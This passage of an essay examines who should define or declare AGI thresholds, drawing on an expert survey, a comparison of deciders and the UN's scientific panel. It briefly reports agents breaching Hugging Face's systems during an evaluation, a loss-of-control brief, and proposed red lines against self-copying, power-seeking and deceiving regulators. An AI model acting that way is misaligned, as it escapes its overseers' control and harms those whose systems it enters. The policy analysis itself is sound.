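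- whether competent testers could agree on the result;
- whether the definition requires breadth, so that nobody can pass by choosing convenient tasks;
- whether it specifies if a system must set its own goals, or if answering prompts is enough;
- whether it makes clear which people or other standard the system has to match;
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, with changes recorded and applied only to later cases.

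A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, which outsiders can verify the result or hear an appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the ratings into a total or score the audit, because a good technical rating could then hide a conflict of interest. For example, a company's definition could be precise and broad but still let the company certify its own products.

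To demonstrate the method, Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from arguments made between 2023 and 2025, rather than quoting a particular person, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Agreed result | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Does the claim pass? |
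|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better results than people on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labour, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear |
| Position in DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
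| Efficiency in learning new skills, as in ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim passed only under the type of definition with the weakest ratings. A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, produced no verdict. Aguilera Briones concludes that the claim isn't false but can't be judged in public until somebody settles the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the rule for certification.

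This result is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the claim mentions superiority on "many" tasks, and only the first type of definition could accept that as enough. The claim sounds stronger than it is because the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require a full range of abilities, while the evidence covers only a selection of tasks.

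Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, assigned every rating and devised the alternative grouping used to check the result. Nobody has yet tested whether other people would give the same ratings, and at least one rating looks doubtful. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" for agreed results because psychologists have a century of experience building tests. But without a fixed exam, graders may disagree, so "partial" would be just as reasonable. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the demonstration isn't a validation, but has published rules for the ratings so that other people can try them.

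Some of the evidence is also out of date. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series, scored 24% in 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. The answer in the bottom row might still be "No", since ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, but the reason given for it would have to change.

### What experts want from thresholds

Researchers from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts to answer questions about how thresholds for advanced AI should work, and 166 responded (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, the respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The survey concerned points at which a system needs more safeguards, not the line between narrow and general AI,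 but anyone drawing that line would face many of the same questions about procedure.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and disagreed more mildly with thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

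They were more willing to let companies take part in checking. The proposal that companies should verify whether their own systems had crossed a threshold averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89 for state bodies and 1.28 for accredited third parties. This is consistent with the −1.43, because the statement that received that score would have given companies sole control, whereas a company could check its system alongside another organisation.

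The experts in the survey disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute (average score 0.28). But they largely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Private-sector experts tended to oppose using compute even to pick out systems for closer examination (−0.17), while the others tended to support it (0.79).

The experts also agreed more on who should be told about a crossed threshold than on what should happen next. They wanted developers to tell an independent public body if a model reached a dangerous level of capability (1.16). They were less sure that such thresholds should determine whether development pauses (0.50), and their answers varied almost as much as those on compute. The average was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a limit on estimated risk should automatically block a release, mainly because the experts distrusted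 current methods of estimating risk. The same distrust would apply to the probabilities and costs in the cost rule.

The survey can't show whether experts want thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and they accept that their questions may have suggested that thresholds were desirable. About 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. The strongest results, on outside checks and conflicts of interest, would probably hold in a better sample, but the small differences between the averages for state bodies and companies might not.

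### Comparing the possible deciders

The experts want panels, but that doesn't settle who should sit on them or what power they should have. The table compares seven bodies that could declare a threshold. Its speeds are rough estimates that assume the body already exists.

| Decider | Knowledge of the system | Interest in the verdict | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access | Large | Its own products | Days |
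| Experts under a contract | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who appoints them | The parties | Weeks or months |
| Regulator | Can demand evidence, may lack skilled staff | Political pressure and lobbying | Companies in its jurisdiction | Months |
| Legislature | Relies on witnesses | Elections and lobbying | Can create new duties | Months or years |
| Court | Hears experts from both sides | Usually none | Mainly the parties | Years, with appeals |
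| International scientific panel | Expert members, little access | Members' employers and funders | Only what governments give it | Months |
| Citizens' assembly | Learns from witnesses | As mixed as the public's | Usually advisory | Months |

Developers know their systems and can act quickly, but they are the worst choice to make a binding decision alone. A declaration may attract investors and also bring new duties, so their interests can bias them either way. Experts hired under a contract can correct some of this bias if both parties choose them, but they have no obvious right to decide for people outside the contract.

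A regulator can close part of the knowledge gap by ordering a developer to hand over evidence, but it then needs staff who can interpret it. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI called the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel also warned that many countries can't evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports.

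Aguilera Briones suggests that a country without its own large AI companies could keep the right to dispute a threshold adopted from abroad and refuse later changes to it, which takes skilled analysts but not a domestic AI industry. But a national ministry may have its own interests, such as protecting a favoured local company, so moving the decision there from a foreign laboratory isn't enough.

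Courts are better at reviewing a threshold than setting one. A judge can check whether a regulator followed its rules, ignored evidence or treated one developer differently from another. If a law referred to "AGI" without defining it, the judge would have to choose the tasks and the comparison group, as the court would have had to do if Musk's request about GPT-4 had gone ahead. A legislature has a better claim to make those choices, but it is poorly suited to testing each new model, because a model could be obsolete by the time legislators voted on it.

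A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear witnesses, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its abortion law before a 2018 referendum. Its members couldn't judge whether a model's test results were reliable, and some experts in the survey doubted that the public knew enough to give useful advice on thresholds. But technical knowledge doesn't settle how much unnecessary regulation people should accept to avoid one missed danger, so an assembly could still help to estimate F and M.

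The work should be divided among the candidates, because each is good at a different part of it. For the retraining law, an assembly could advise on the costs of each kind of error, and the legislature could set the purpose and consequence. Accredited laboratories could run the tests, a regulator could apply the rule, and a court could hear appeals. This would be slower than letting a developer decide, but only the testing and the regulator's decision would have to be repeated for each new system.

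### The UN's panel and the proposals for an agency

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but its task is to assess evidence, not to declare thresholds. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a regular global discussion of AI governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and expects to publish a fuller one in 2027.

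The panel includes a finding only if there is broad scientific consensus, according to The National. That is sensible for a summary of the science but could make the panel slow to warn of danger. Suppose a safety rule required action when the chance that a system had crossed the line was above 20%, and most members put that chance at 40%. They would have no consensus that the system had crossed the line, but they might still agree that the chance was above 20%. A panel with a role in safety decisions should therefore vote on the probability.

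The panel's members also haven't made AGI a separate subject. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, Glenn (2026) quotes Bengio as regretting that the panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said that members were more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and that members with industry ties and some academics resisted more hypothetical subjects. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the possible loss of human control.

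By September that had changed. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on how OpenAI's agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that summer. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel could discuss that danger without deciding whether the agents were AGI. It also showed it could assess a particular incident within months, though assessing a model before release would require access that the developer might refuse.

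*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties wouldn't show that a finding is wrong. But if the panel's findings imposed duties on those companies, it would need to publish each member's interests and exclude members with a direct stake from the decision.

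Other people want the UN to go much further. In May 2025, The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) presented the conclusions of a separate group, which Glenn chaired and which included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Millennium Project is a think tank that Glenn heads. The group called for:

- a special session of the General Assembly on AGI;
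- an observatory to track progress and warn governments;
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a UN convention on AGI;
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for it.

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which convened the group, consists of former presidents of the Assembly. In the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI*, dw2 (2025) likens the council to Britain's House of Lords. This overstates the council's formal power, since the Lords can amend and delay laws, while the council can only try to persuade the Assembly's current member countries.

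The certification proposal also lacks a threshold. The group defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, but didn't specify which tasks, which people to compare it with, or what score it would need. Glenn's slides define "early AGI" in similar terms and note that some people think it already exists. Even inspectors who were very good at checking whether a system was secure might not know which systems needed a certificate.

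In his earlier paper, Glenn compared seven designs for an international body and found a weakness in each. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would be easy to understand but probably too static. A body like the UN's climate panel could assess the science, but that approach hasn't produced a system for governing the climate. Common standards for audits and licences could influence which systems people buy, but every country would have to ratify the agreement. He thought a treaty and a working system might take ten or twenty years or more, which is too late for a decision about an AI model due next spring.

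### The case for having no AGI threshold

A government could avoid most of these problems by never declaring AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between AGI and the first nuclear test, and argue that such a declaration would give people nothing to act on. A hospital still wouldn't know whether a system could safely read scans, and a government wouldn't know which safeguards to require. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects depend on how people adopt it over many years. On this view, an official body has no important date to announce.

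People who expect much faster change can also oppose an AGI threshold. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met at the US Capitol to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad agreement that the dangers grow as systems get better at reasoning, research and working without supervision, rather than depending on a single milestone. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, paid for the event, so the participants' concern about risk is no surprise, but the institute has no obvious interest in dropping the AGI milestone.

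The argument is strong where a specific ability causes the harm. A system that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it couldn't write a novel or plan a holiday. A rule that applied only to AGI wouldn't cover that system, but it could burden one that was good at nearly everything and had no dangerous skills. Testers can also check for weapons knowledge directly, without deciding how much weight to give music or long-term memory.

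A regulator could start from existing lists of red lines for AI. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. None of the five requires a definition of general intelligence. Under their proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers or regulators about such abilities.

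Separate thresholds still involve conventions, because someone has to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial" and how to combine the conditions. According to Glenn's slides, the head of Microsoft's AI work thinks people should shut a system down when it can improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Under that rule, a system with three of the four abilities could keep running. Someone who thought three were dangerous enough to justify a shutdown would want a different rule, and the dispute would resemble the one about averaging scores for AGI.

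Some specific abilities are also very broad. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that US agencies set thresholds for automating research and development, working autonomously for long periods and contributing to military or strategic decisions. A system that could run a research programme for six months would have to read, reason, write, plan, use computers and recover from mistakes. A threshold for this ability wouldn't mention AGI, but testers would still have to decide which kinds of research counted and how reliably the system had to do them.

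The best argument for a general threshold is that a list of specific dangers misses abilities nobody has thought of. OpenAI's researchers didn't know in advance when their models would begin to solve open mathematical problems, and a regulator who tests for five dangers could likewise miss a sixth. A broadly capable model can surprise its testers in more ways, which is a reason to examine it before anyone can name the harm. But this requires only a general trigger for closer inspection, which can be set far below AGI. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already work roughly this way.

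A few rules do need a trigger closer to AGI because they concern the breadth of what AI can do. If AI replaces translators but not accountants, some translators can retrain as accountants. If it can do both jobs and most other office work, retraining for another office job won't help much, and a government may need wage insurance or a different tax system. A measure of how many jobs AI can do would detect that change, while separate tests for hacking and weapons would not. Legislators could write that measure into law without using the term AGI.
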